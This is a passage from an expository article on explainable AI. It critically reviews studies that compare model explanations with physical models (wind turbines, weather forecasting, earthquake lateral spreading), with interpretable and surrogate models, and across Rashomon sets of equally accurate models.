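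Letzgus and Müller tested the choice of reference point by altering the data to imitate turbines that face up to 15° away from the wind, which reduces power by up to about 10%. They trained a small network on these data and compared its attributions for misalignment with the known power loss. The attributions were the wrong size when the reference was the lowest values or the averages, but much closer to the known loss when it was the typical conditions at the current wind speed with no misalignment.

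Their scale-free score for comparing models with the physics is

$$R^2_{\text{phys}} = 0.8\,R^2_{v} + 0.15\,R^2_{\rho} + 0.05\,R^2_{\text{TI}}.$$

The terms measure how well the two models' attributions correlate for wind speed, density and turbulence intensity, and the weights reflect how much each feature affects the output.

### Training on a few weeks or months

Letzgus and Müller expected models with more physical explanations to perform better in unfamiliar conditions. To test this, they shortened the training period to between two weeks and twelve months but tested every model on the full second year. For each length, they trained 12 models of each kind, with training periods spread over the first year. They held back a random fifth of each period for validation and analysed only the models that beat the physical model on this validation data, about 91% of the total.

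Many models trained on less than six months of data had large errors in the test year despite promising validation errors. For training periods of up to three months, validation error had a correlation of only 0.26 with test error. The correlation between $R^2_{\text{phys}}$ and test error was −0.63, so models whose explanations were more physical tended to have smaller errors. Based on the squared correlations, validation error accounts for about 7% of the variance in test error and $R^2_{\text{phys}}$ for about 40%. Some models trained on only two weeks of data were more accurate than the physical model over the whole test year when those two weeks were representative.

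This is good evidence that the comparison with physics contained information that validation error lacked, but weaker evidence that explanations were needed to get it. The validation data come from the same few weeks as the training data, so they can't show how a model trained in calm weather behaves in a storm. The physical model covers storms, and the method calls for calculating attributions on a representative dataset. If that dataset included conditions from the whole year, an engineer could have compared the two models' predicted power on it without measured output or attributions.

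The results for individual features suggest that this simpler check might have worked well. Agreement on each feature correlated with test error at −0.84, −0.61 and −0.26, apparently for wind speed, density and turbulence in that order. Agreement on wind speed alone correlated more strongly with test error than the full score did. Wind speed accounts for most of the predicted power, and the attributions add up to nearly all of it, so agreement on wind speed is almost the same as a correlation between the two models' predictions. Letzgus and Müller don't report how well a direct correlation between predictions would have done.

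The study design may also explain part of the gap between 0.26 and −0.63. Excluding models with poor validation errors narrows the range of validation error, which usually weakens its correlation with other measures. The analysis also pools training periods of different lengths. Longer periods tended to bring both better agreement and lower test error, so part of the −0.63 correlation may reflect the amount of training data. That part would not help an engineer choose between models trained on the same three months of data.

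The number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four lengths of training period, 12 periods of each length, five kinds of model and four turbines give 960 models before the selection. But training periods longer than a month overlap, and all the models share one site, one training year and one test year. Repeating the test on turbines in a different climate would be more informative than adding hundreds of models from this site.

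### Training on a full year

With a full year of training data, the learned models had smaller errors than the physical model on every turbine. The large network had the lowest average root mean squared error over the four turbines, at 33.64 kilowatts, compared with 43.77 for the physical model.

$R^2_{\text{phys}}$ ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Letzgus and Müller describe the highest-scoring model as capturing the physics almost like a textbook, and the lowest-scoring one as failing in most respects. Even the lowest score was 0.87 because agreement on wind speed, which averaged 1.00 to two decimal places for every kind of model on every turbine, contributes 0.80 to the score. The range from 0.87 to 0.98 therefore corresponds to agreement of about 0.35 to 0.90 on density and turbulence combined.

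Giving the three features equal weight makes the differences easier to see. On turbine A, the small network's average ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values, while its test error had a standard deviation of just 0.54 kilowatts.

The relationship between agreement and accuracy also varied by turbine. On turbines B and C, the explanations of the most accurate models agreed closely with those of the physical model. On A and D, Letzgus and Müller found that the models that improved most on the physical model also differed most from it in their explanations. The table gives test errors in kilowatts and the average agreement over the three features.

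| Model | Error, turbine A | Agreement, turbine A | Error, turbine D | Agreement, turbine D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 53.52 | 1 | 42.08 | 1 |
| Piecewise linear | 37.51 | 0.84 | 39.35 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 36.67 | 0.68 | 36.73 | 0.87 |
| Piecewise polynomial | 35.86 | 0.62 | 36.97 | 0.80 |
| Small network | 35.67 | 0.75 | 36.46 | 0.77 |
| Large network | 34.50 | 0.62 | 35.52 | 0.82 |

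The pattern is loose, especially on D, but on both turbines the learned model closest to the physical model was also the least accurate. This would make sense if the physical model misses something about those turbines. The physical model was much less accurate on A than on B, where its error was 37.19 kilowatts, so departing from it could improve a learned model's accuracy more on A. But a spurious pattern that holds in both the training and test data would also lower the error, as with the newsgroup classifier.

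Letzgus (2022), in *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models*, reported a similar result for two turbines, using a physical model with a power curve fitted to the training data. Agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.95. The large networks had the lowest test errors and, on average, the explanations furthest from the physical model's. The data came from the same open source, so this is an earlier stage of the same work, not an independent replication.

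A difference in scale, which $R^2_{\text{phys}}$ does not measure, may also come from an error in the physical model. Even learned models with high scores attributed more power to density and turbulence than the physical model did. Letzgus and Müller mention that more advanced physical simulations also suggest larger effects for these two inputs.

They also tried three ways to make the large network's explanations more physical: penalising large weights more heavily, removing training records on which the physical model was far off, and training the network to predict only the physical model's errors. For turbine A, choosing a network by test error alone would have given an error of 34.36 kilowatts and an $R^2_{\text{phys}}$ of 0.898. The changes raised $R^2_{\text{phys}}$ to as much as 0.965, and some of the adjusted networks had errors of around 35 kilowatts, less than 2% higher. But these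 networks were trained on a full year of data, so their errors don't show whether raising the score makes a network more robust to unrepresentative training data, which is the main reason for wanting a high score.

### Accuracy and agreement with the physical model's predictions

None of these correlations measures how close a learned model's predictions are to the physical model's. The test errors compare predictions with the measured output $y$. They do constrain the difference between the two models, though, by the triangle inequality:

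$$\bigl|\text{RMSE}(g,y)-\text{RMSE}(f,y)\bigr|\ \le\ \text{RMSE}(f,g)\ \le\ \text{RMSE}(g,y)+\text{RMSE}(f,y).$$

For the large network and the physical model on turbine A, the typical difference between predictions must be between 19 and 88 kilowatts.

Whether the two models' predictions count as similar depends on the purpose. If the turbine's output has a standard deviation of 500 kilowatts, even a difference of 88 kilowatts between the predictions gives an $R^2$ of 0.97. By that measure the models predict almost alike, which fits their near-perfect agreement on wind speed. But the network's error is only 19 kilowatts lower than the physical model's, so a difference of this size matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the network is worth using.

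The two experiments therefore support different conclusions about whether similar explanations indicate accuracy. When training data were scarce, many learned models did worse than the physical model in the test year, and similarity to its explanations was a sign of accuracy. With a full year of training data, the physical model was the least accurate, so a learned model could improve on it only by making different predictions. On two turbines, the models that improved on it more tended to have less similar explanations.

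### Weather models

Researchers have since compared AI weather models with physics-based ones, mostly through sensitivities. A sensitivity is the gradient of some forecast quantity, such as tomorrow's wind energy over a region, with respect to today's temperature or moisture at one place. Backpropagation calculates these gradients directly for a neural network, but for a physics-based model researchers need a separate program called an adjoint, which is difficult to write and relies on a linear approximation that usually becomes inaccurate after a few days.

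In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay during cyclone Xynthia in 2010 depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. SFNO, the neural network they studied, forecasts 73 variables six hours ahead, so they ran it six times in a row and took the gradient through all six steps. They compared the result with published sensitivities from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

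The maps looked very similar. Both had the highest moisture sensitivity along the same narrow filament of humid air west of the Azores, and both had an S-shaped pattern of wind sensitivity off Portugal. There were also differences:

- SFNO's sensitivities were smoother, with lower peaks.
- SFNO was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason.
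- SFNO depended heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels. COAMPS calculates this from other variables and doesn't use it as an input.

Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative" and give no similarity score. The two models started from different estimates of the atmosphere and had different grids, variables and definitions of kinetic energy. In some cases the researchers had to compare related quantities, such as relative humidity in one model with specific humidity in the other. The result is for a single storm, which was in SFNO's training data but made up only about 0.01% of the training samples.

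The study doesn't show whether the similar sensitivities of SFNO and COAMPS came with similar forecasts, because it compares SFNO's forecast with that of a different physics-based model, the European weather centre's IFS. Measured against a reconstruction of the actual weather, SFNO's error in kinetic energy was 58 m²/s² and the IFS's was 82 m²/s². Some of that gap may be because SFNO started from the same reconstruction used to measure the errors, while the IFS started from its own analysis.

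A further experiment comes closer to comparing predictions. Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting conditions slightly in the direction that the sensitivities indicated, then ran SFNO again. The wind energy over the Bay of Biscay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the change lowered it by up to the same amount. The pattern was comparable to that from COAMPS in the earlier study, but surface pressure changed less. The two models therefore had similar gradients for wind energy but different responses in surface pressure. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that the network may not link its variables consistently.

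*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) makes a better-matched comparison by setting up the physics-based model MPAS to match the resolution and upper boundary of the AI model GraphCast as closely as possible.

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) evaluated the gradients of two other AI weather models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later paper by Tian's group that compares these gradients with those of a version of MPAS. GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large and lacked the upwind structure that physics predicts. NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one altitude to the next. The gradients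 were numerically exact, so the explanation method did not cause these problems.

Higgs and colleagues also describe a more favourable result for GraphDOP, a network trained directly on weather observations. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examines it with methods that forecasters developed for physics-based systems. The observations that most influenced its forecasts formed physically coherent patterns, and the ranking of observation types was sensible. These findings match experts' expectations, but experts would probably accept a range of patterns as sensible.

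Higgs and colleagues tested how accuracy relates to physical sensitivities using the Lorenz-63 equations, a simulated system simple enough for its sensitivities to be calculated exactly. The equations describe three variables that trace a chaotic path around two lobes. A network trained to predict the state a short time ahead had an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Within the lobes, where small errors hardly grow, its forecasts tended to be most accurate, but its sensitivities matched those of the equations least well. In the corridor between the lobes, its forecasts were somewhat less accurate and its sensitivities matched better. Higgs and colleagues argue that where errors don't grow, a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

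This is a convincing reason not to infer physical sensitivities from accurate forecasts, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Higgs and colleagues scored the match by cosine similarity and found that it was higher where the system stretches small differences much more in some directions than in others. There, a network can score well by getting the dominant direction right, while in the lobes it must get more of the details right. This stretching was also only weakly correlated with forecast error (rank correlation 0.23). Higgs and colleagues add that the same gap has not been tested in operational weather models.

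### A plausible explanation for a prediction that breaks a rule

Engineers often have no physical model to run and only check whether an explanation looks reasonable. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example where this check fails. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground that an earthquake has liquefied. Kumar trained boosted trees on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where it would happen. The inputs were groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), ground slope and peak shaking. The model was 82.5% accurate on test sites.

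Kumar wrote four rules that a physically reasonable model should follow. One is that it shouldn't predict spreading where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, since dry soil near the surface doesn't liquefy. Another is that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. A solver program then searched the model's entire input range and found violations of all four rules.

At one input with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model gave a 91% probability of spreading. The SHAP values, in log-odds, were as follows.

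| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Peak shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Kumar argues that an engineer would find the prediction reasonable for a site near a free face with strong shaking and a steep slope. Groundwater depth, the one feature that should have ruled out spreading, ranks last.

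The SHAP values appear to be correct. They add up to 2.68, and the prediction is 2.31, which implies a baseline of −0.37, or a probability of about 41%. This is close to the share of sites in the data that did spread (42%). The sign for groundwater is also right, since deep groundwater lowers the predicted risk, so a check of signs would have missed the violation. But the groundwater contribution is too small in magnitude. With the other contributions unchanged, it would have had to be −2.43 or lower to bring the probability down to 50% or less.

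A numerical comparison with an analytical model might have revealed it. In a model that follows the groundwater rule, depth would have to outweigh all the other features at this site, so its SHAP value would probably be large and negative. The engineer in Kumar's example compares the explanation only with a general idea of what causes spreading, and many models fit that idea.

A plot of the SHAP values for shaking across the test sites exposes the violation of the shaking rule, which is not visible in explanations of individual sites. The values fall as shaking increases from 0.42 to 0.52 g, when they should rise. Other violations are too small to find by sampling. Under one rule, the model shouldn't predict spreading at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from a free face. Kumar tested the model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of this rule, but the solver found one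 in 0.19 seconds. The violation spans only about 5 metres of distance to the free face.

A model that breaks one of these rules doesn't necessarily make a wrong prediction. Kumar describes the thresholds as specific to Christchurch, and the solver's examples are artificial inputs with no measured outcome. On the measured sites, models that followed the rules more closely were less accurate. Forcing the boosted trees to respond to groundwater, distance and shaking in the right direction cut their accuracy to 69.3%, and they still broke three of the rules. Of the 33 models that Kumar trained, the one that followed the most rules followed three and was 67.2% accurate.

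This resembles the results for turbines A and D, where models closer to the physics were less accurate on data similar to their training data. In the turbine study, physical explanations indicated accurate predictions mainly when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. Kumar's test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the constrained and unconstrained models could rank differently if tested on another earthquake.

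## Interpretable models trained on the same data or fitted to the black box

Most prediction tasks, such as estimating who will repay a loan, have no physical model like those for turbines and weather. For these tasks, an analyst can train an interpretable model and use it as the reference. It can learn from the recorded outcomes, as the black box did, or from the black box's predictions, in which case it is called a surrogate.

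### Separate training on the same outcomes

Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa (2022), in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, looked for readable rules in six small datasets (banknotes, glass, cancer, irises, wine and Titanic passengers). They trained a decision tree, which is already a set of rules, and seven kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. For the black boxes, they used the programs Anchor, Lux and Lore to extract a rule for each case. They then used the extracted rules as a classifier and scored its predictions against the true labels.

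The decision tree scored higher than the extracted rules on banknotes, irises and glass. Anchor's rules scored slightly higher than the tree on cancer and wine, and considerably higher on the Titanic data. But for each program, the comparison used only the one black box out of seven whose rules scored best, which gave the extracted rules an advantage over the single tree.

Despite the paper's title, these are comparisons of accuracy. Two sets of rules can be equally accurate but use different features. Kuk and colleagues did not measure how similar the rules were or how often the tree and the black boxes gave the same label.

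Explanation similarity was the main subject of a master's thesis by de Bondt (2020), *A Quantitative Comparison of Local Explanation Methods*. It compares four classifiers on eight datasets:

- SLIM, a scoring system that adds up whole-number points
- logistic regression
- an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one learned curve per feature
- XGBoost, a black box made of boosted trees, explained with SHAP

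Each method assigns every feature a contribution to the prediction, so de Bondt could calculate the cosine similarity between any two explanations of the same case. The table also lists each model's AUC on test data, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | AUC, logistic | AUC, EBM | AUC, XGBoost | Cosine, logistic and XGBoost | Cosine, EBM and XGBoost |
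|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.905 |
| Heart disease | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.535 | 0.790 |
| Cancer survival | 0.674 | 0.630 | 0.632 | −0.108 | 0.878 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.992 | −0.076 | 0.857 |
| Mammography | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.746 |
| Spam | 0.958 | 0.692 | 0.974 | 0.718 | 0.002 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.714 | 0.371 |
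| Income | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.422 | 0.760 |

SLIM's AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.993. Averaged over the datasets, the cosine similarity between explanations was 0.721 for SLIM and logistic regression, 0.664 for the EBM and XGBoost, and between 0.332 and 0.494 for the other four pairs. De Bondt concludes that linear models have explanations similar to those of other linear models, and nonlinear models to those of other nonlinear models.

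The breast cancer results cast doubt on that conclusion. Logistic regression and XGBoost both separate the classes almost perfectly, yet their explanations are slightly opposed on average. A likely reason is the mismatch in definitions that also affected some tests on transparent models. The thesis defines a feature's contribution in a linear model as its weight times its value, while SHAP measures contributions relative to an average. If a logistic regression has a weight of −0.01 per year of age and the average patient is 52, then for a 40-year-old, age contributes −0.40 under the thesis's definition but has a SHAP value of +0.12. Because the signs can differ, even two explanations of the same logistic regression, one under each definition, could have a negative cosine similarity.

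EBM contributions are also measured from an average, so the two most similar pairs are the only pairs that share a definition of contribution. We can't tell from the study whether they are similar because of that definition or because of the kind of model.

The same problem affects de Bondt's test on simulated data. All four models predicted about equally well, but the linear models' explanations matched the ones the thesis treats as correct, while those of the EBM and XGBoost were far off. In the fully linear version, each year of experience and each weekly working hour adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so the thesis takes $(2,16)$ as the correct explanation for someone with 5 years' experience and a 40-hour week. But the averages are 10 years and 40 hours, so a perfect model's SHAP values are $(-2,0)$, and their cosine with $(2,16)$ is −0.12. The experiment therefore doesn't support the thesis's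 advice to prefer linear models' explanations when the data are linear.

De Bondt kept only cases that all four models labelled the same, and dropped cases where an explanation was all zeros. The two filters made the test sets 43% smaller on average, but the thesis doesn't report how much of the reduction came from disagreement between the models.

### Studies that measure both kinds of similarity

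*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained logistic regression and four tree ensembles, including XGBoost and a random forest, on 24 datasets. It used SHAP to explain every model, which avoids a mismatch between explanation methods. Average accuracy was 79% for logistic regression and 82 to 83% for the ensembles. All five models gave the same label to about 68% of test cases, and the study compared explanations only on those.

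Even there, the rank correlation between SHAP values averaged only 0.415 between logistic regression and an ensemble, compared with 0.676 between two ensembles. On census data about income, XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. At least one of the top three features differed in 99.5% of the 200 cases examined. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that make the same predictions.

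Thackshanaramana describes such models as having identical predictions, but the study matched only their labels. The paper's mathematical argument depends on this distinction. According to this argument, the gap persists with any amount of data when the true relationship contains an interaction, because trees can represent the interaction and a linear model can't. But in that case the models' scores must differ too. By the earlier $2\varepsilon$ bound, models with nearly equal scores on every input that SHAP queries would have nearly equal SHAP values. So the results are strong evidence that matching labels don't guarantee matching explanations, but they don't show the same for matching scores.

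Part of the gap may also come from the calculation method, which was exact for the trees but used 1,000 samples for logistic regression. The paper's check for sampling noise repeated only the exact calculation, so getting the same answer ten times doesn't rule out noise in the logistic regression results.

The paper calls a smaller experiment its central result. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The 0.676 between different ensembles is a fairer comparison for the 0.369.

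*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer connection using a simulation of urban segregation. The study trained 16 models to predict the simulation's results from five inputs, such as population density and residents' intolerance of unlike neighbours. They included linear regression, a quadratic formula and a decision tree, as well as neural networks and other black boxes. Engineers call such models surrogates of the simulation, but they count as separately trained here because they all learned from the same simulated outcomes.

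For each of the 120 pairs formed by the 16 models, Saves and colleagues calculated how similar the predictions were and how similar the SHAP values were. They then correlated the two similarities across pairs. This correlation was about 0.85 when they measured both similarities by ordinary correlation, and ranged from 0.27 to 0.92 with other measures. Models with similar predictions therefore tended to have similar explanations.

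The two studies are compatible. Saves and colleagues chose the simulation's inputs to cover the whole range of possibilities, so the features are close to independent. SHAP's recombined inputs then look much like the real ones, and similar predictions constrain the explanations. Census features such as education and occupation are correlated, which weakens the constraint. The 16 models also varied greatly in quality, with errors from 4.31 to 11.75. A poor model is likely to differ from a good one in both predictions and explanations, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Such a correlation doesn't show how well prediction similarity would distinguish between models that are all accurate.

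Saves and colleagues argue that when different kinds of model agree in both their predictions and their explanations, they are unlikely to share the same artefact. This is reasonable for artefacts of a model's form, such as the steps in a decision tree, but less so for flaws in the data, since all 16 models learned from the same 50 input combinations. Saves and colleagues also found that the models' explanations fell into two groups, and they warn that in most cases the explanations describe the fitted model, not the simulation.

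### Fitting a surrogate to the black box

A surrogate differs from a separately trained model only in its training targets, which are the black box's predictions. For linear models, this makes the relationship between the two designs simple. Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, let $y$ be the outcomes, and let $f$ be the black box's predictions. Least squares gives the coefficients

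$$\hat\beta_{\text{surrogate}}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top f,\qquad \hat\beta_{\text{regression}}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top(y-f)$, the coefficients from a linear regression of the black box's errors on the inputs. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, the surrogate and the ordinary regression are the same model. The surrogate then gives the analyst no information about the black box beyond what the data alone provide.

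In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate was clearly worse at predicting the actual costs than the ordinary regression. This suggests that the network's errors had a linear pattern, which the network could have corrected.

Linear surrogates cannot capture curved relationships, so Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted sums of curves, one per feature. They trained a small and a large neural network on each of five datasets. The root mean squared errors for bicycle rentals show why fidelity is a poor guide to accuracy.

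| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's error on actual rentals | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Surrogate's difference from the network | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Surrogate's error on actual rentals | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The small network's surrogate matched it much more closely, but only because the small network had learned less. The small network predicted rentals no better than the large network's surrogate did. On the pneumonia and credit risk data, by contrast, the large network's surrogates had about the same AUC as the network itself.

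A surrogate made of a separate curve for each feature can also leave out part of what a network uses. Tan and colleagues tested this with a formula that includes the terms $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, where every feature is uniform between −1 and 1. The average of $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ over $x_3$ is $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, so the surrogate added a peak of this shape to the curve for $x_4$. The average of $x_1x_2$ over either feature is zero, so this term did not change the curve for $x_2$. The curves therefore don't show that the effect of $x_2$ reverses when $x_1$ changes sign.

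The missing interaction does affect measured fidelity. The root mean square difference between the surrogate and the network was 0.35. The standard deviation of $x_1x_2$ is one third, so the missing interaction would account for about nine tenths of the squared difference. Fidelity can therefore show that a surrogate has left something out, but not which features are involved.

When effects were additive, the curves reflected the network and not just the data. In a formula without interactions, an accurate network's curves closely matched the true ones, while a less accurate network's curves captured only their general shape. Mismatches also helped to locate errors. The accurate network's error was 0.17 on inputs where its curves departed from the truth, compared with 0.14 overall. The less accurate network's error was 0.42 on inputs where its curves were right, compared with 0.48 overall.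 These differences are modest, but they are direct evidence that similar explanations can indicate accurate predictions at particular inputs.

### Comparing the surrogate's explanations with the black box's

Researchers rarely check whether a surrogate uses the same features as the black box. The review *Unifying VXAI* lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's. A website by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists three works on "internal fidelity", the review's term for comparing the two models' explanations.

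*Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019), one of the three, proposes fitting a surrogate and calculating SHAP values on that, because they are slow to calculate for most black boxes but fast for decision trees. This only works if the surrogate's explanations resemble the black box's. To test this, Messalas and colleagues introduced Top j Similarity, which DFKI describes as an average of the top-k overlap defined earlier.

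Scores on this measure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two models ranked $d$ features at random, their top $j$ would overlap by $j/d$ on average. This is 10% for the top 3 of 30 features but 83% for the top 5 of 6, so a high score may mean very little on a dataset with few features.

Local surrogates such as LIME's need separate checks, because each covers only one input and its neighbourhood. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi published a set of measures for them in 2021, called LEAF:

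- **Conciseness:** how many features the explanation uses.
- **Local concordance:** whether the surrogate matches the black box at the input being explained.
- **Local fidelity:** whether it matches across the neighbourhood.
- **Reiteration similarity:** whether repeated runs select the same features.
- **Prescriptivity:** whether a change to the input that should alter the label, according to the surrogate, has that effect on the black box.

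Only prescriptivity comes close to testing whether the two models use the same features, because it changes the input in a direction taken from the surrogate. If the surrogate relies on the wrong feature, changing that feature won't have the expected effect on the black box's prediction. DFKI describes prescriptivity as comparing counterfactuals (altered inputs that would receive a different label) to see whether the two models' decision boundaries match.

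Concordance should be distinguished from fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which the surrogate matched the black box better at inputs some distance from the one being explained. Most of the sampled inputs were that far away, so the average error understated the error near the input being explained. The paper recommends reporting the error at that input alongside the average, whether the altered inputs are realistic, and how much the explanation changes with the sampling procedure. It also compares the surrogate's error with that of a simple reference predictor, since a small error is unimpressive if the black box's output hardly varies near that input.

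### Rudin's objection and the reply

Rudin objects that surrogates can rely on different variables from the model they imitate, as in the COMPAS example. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) describe surrogates as summary statistics of the predictions that don't explain what the black box is doing. They also criticize ProPublica's linear model because COMPAS seems to depend on age in a nonlinear way. After an earlier analysis subtracted this age curve, machine learning methods found no evidence that the score also depended on race.

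A small example shows how a missing curve can turn into an apparent effect of group membership. Suppose that a black box gives scores of 8, 2 and 0 to people aged 20, 40 and 60, and ignores which group they belong to. In the data, half of group A are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The linear surrogate

$$g=12-0.2\times\text{age}-2B,$$

where $B$ is 1 for members of group B and 0 otherwise, reproduces every score exactly. Its $R^2$ is 1, yet it subtracts 2 points for belonging to group B. The groups have the same average age, so checking for a linear correlation between age and group would not reveal the problem. Running both models on a 40-year-old from group A would, because the black box returns 2 and the surrogate returns 4. Outsiders can't run that test on COMPAS.

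Rudin and Carlson also argue that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, and one with poor fidelity can't be trusted. They recommend training an interpretable model for the task instead, which they say can usually be about as accurate. De Bondt's results support this for small tabular datasets, since XGBoost's AUC was never more than 0.016 above that of logistic regression. The argument is weaker for auditors, who have to assess someone else's deployed black box and can't replace it.

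The usual reply is that a surrogate can still be a useful summary if the analyst reports its fidelity and limits. Very low fidelity shows that a surrogate should not be used. For example, when Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve $x\sin x$, the linear surrogate's $R^2$ was −0.01, clearly too low for it to be useful. Reporting fidelity separately for different kinds of input also shows where a surrogate is less faithful. In the house price example, the surrogate's $R^2$ was only 0.29 in the poorest tenth of the income range, far lower than elsewhere.

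*φ-Table* (2025) goes further by reporting a surrogate's coefficients together with its fidelity and their stability, meaning how much they change when the analyst refits the surrogate to resampled data. The stability check guards against coefficients that depend on a few unusual cases. But it wouldn't have helped in the two-group example, where fidelity is perfect and every resample that includes all three ages gives the same coefficient of −2. Fidelity and stability support a surrogate as a summary of the predictions, but to conclude that the black box uses a feature, the analyst has to change that feature and run the black box again.

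Tan and colleagues fitted a surrogate model to a network that predicts credit risk. Predicted risk should have fallen as the time since a customer last opened an account increased, but the surrogate's curve rose. To check the curve, they set that feature to a range of values for every customer and ran the network on the altered records. The network's prediction rose for 70% of customers, so the surrogate matched the general pattern, but its single curve did not describe the other 30%.

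## Equally accurate models compared with one another

When two models trained on the same data have different explanations, this may be because one predicts worse. Researchers can largely rule this out by comparing models from the same Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 to ask which explanation to believe when several models fit the data equally well.

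Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models under consideration, $L(f)$ the error of model $f$, and $f^*$ the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Some studies set the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest error. For most kinds of model, researchers can't list every model within the tolerance, so they train a pool and keep the best ones. The resulting set depends on which models they chose to train.

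### Equal accuracy without equal predictions

Two binary classifiers disagree on a case only when exactly one of them is wrong. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they have no mistakes in common. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves more generally that a model whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best model $f^*$ can disagree with $f^*$ on at most $2L(f^*)+\varepsilon$ of cases, where $L$ is the share of cases a model misclassifies.

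One of their examples reaches this limit. It has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination, and a case is positive when exactly one feature is present. The four best linear classifiers each get 75 cases right, and any two of them disagree on 50 cases. Two of the four have opposite explanations. One predicts a positive when $x_1+x_2>0.5$ and the other when $x_1+x_2<1.5$, so both features count towards a positive in the first model and against it in the second.

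Marx and colleagues also measured disagreement among linear classifiers on the COMPAS reoffending data. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. The share rose to 44% when counting everyone whose prediction was changed by at least one competing model, because different models change the predictions for different people.

A Rashomon set shows how much explanations can vary when accuracy is nearly fixed, which helps an analyst judge a match with a reference model. Suppose that a network's attributions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a physical model's. If a hundred equally accurate networks all score about 0.9, the match is no reason to prefer this one, but it does distinguish this one if their scores range from 0.4 to 0.9. The range was wide in the wind turbine study, where retraining the same small network changed its agreement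 with the physics much more than its accuracy.

### Tests within a Rashomon set

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests whether differences between models' explanations correspond to differences in their behavior. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for $x$ and $\pi-x$.

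They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices (20,640 records, 8 features) and red wine quality (1,599 records, 11 features). The models included linear and polynomial regressions, kernel methods, tree ensembles, boosted trees and neural networks. The Rashomon set contained every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the lowest. On the housing data this left 16 models, all boosted trees. On the wine data it left 27, of which 16 were random forests or similar ensembles and 11 were boosted trees.

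Models with similar errors can still make different predictions. The lowest error on the housing data was 0.200, so the set could include models with errors up to 0.230. By the triangle inequality, the mean squared difference between the predictions of two such models could be as high as 0.92. Spieker and colleagues do not report the actual differences.

They explained each model with SHAP and LIME at 50 test inputs, then shifted individual features and recorded how the predictions changed. The table gives the share of cases that broke each of five expectations.

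| Expected behaviour | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
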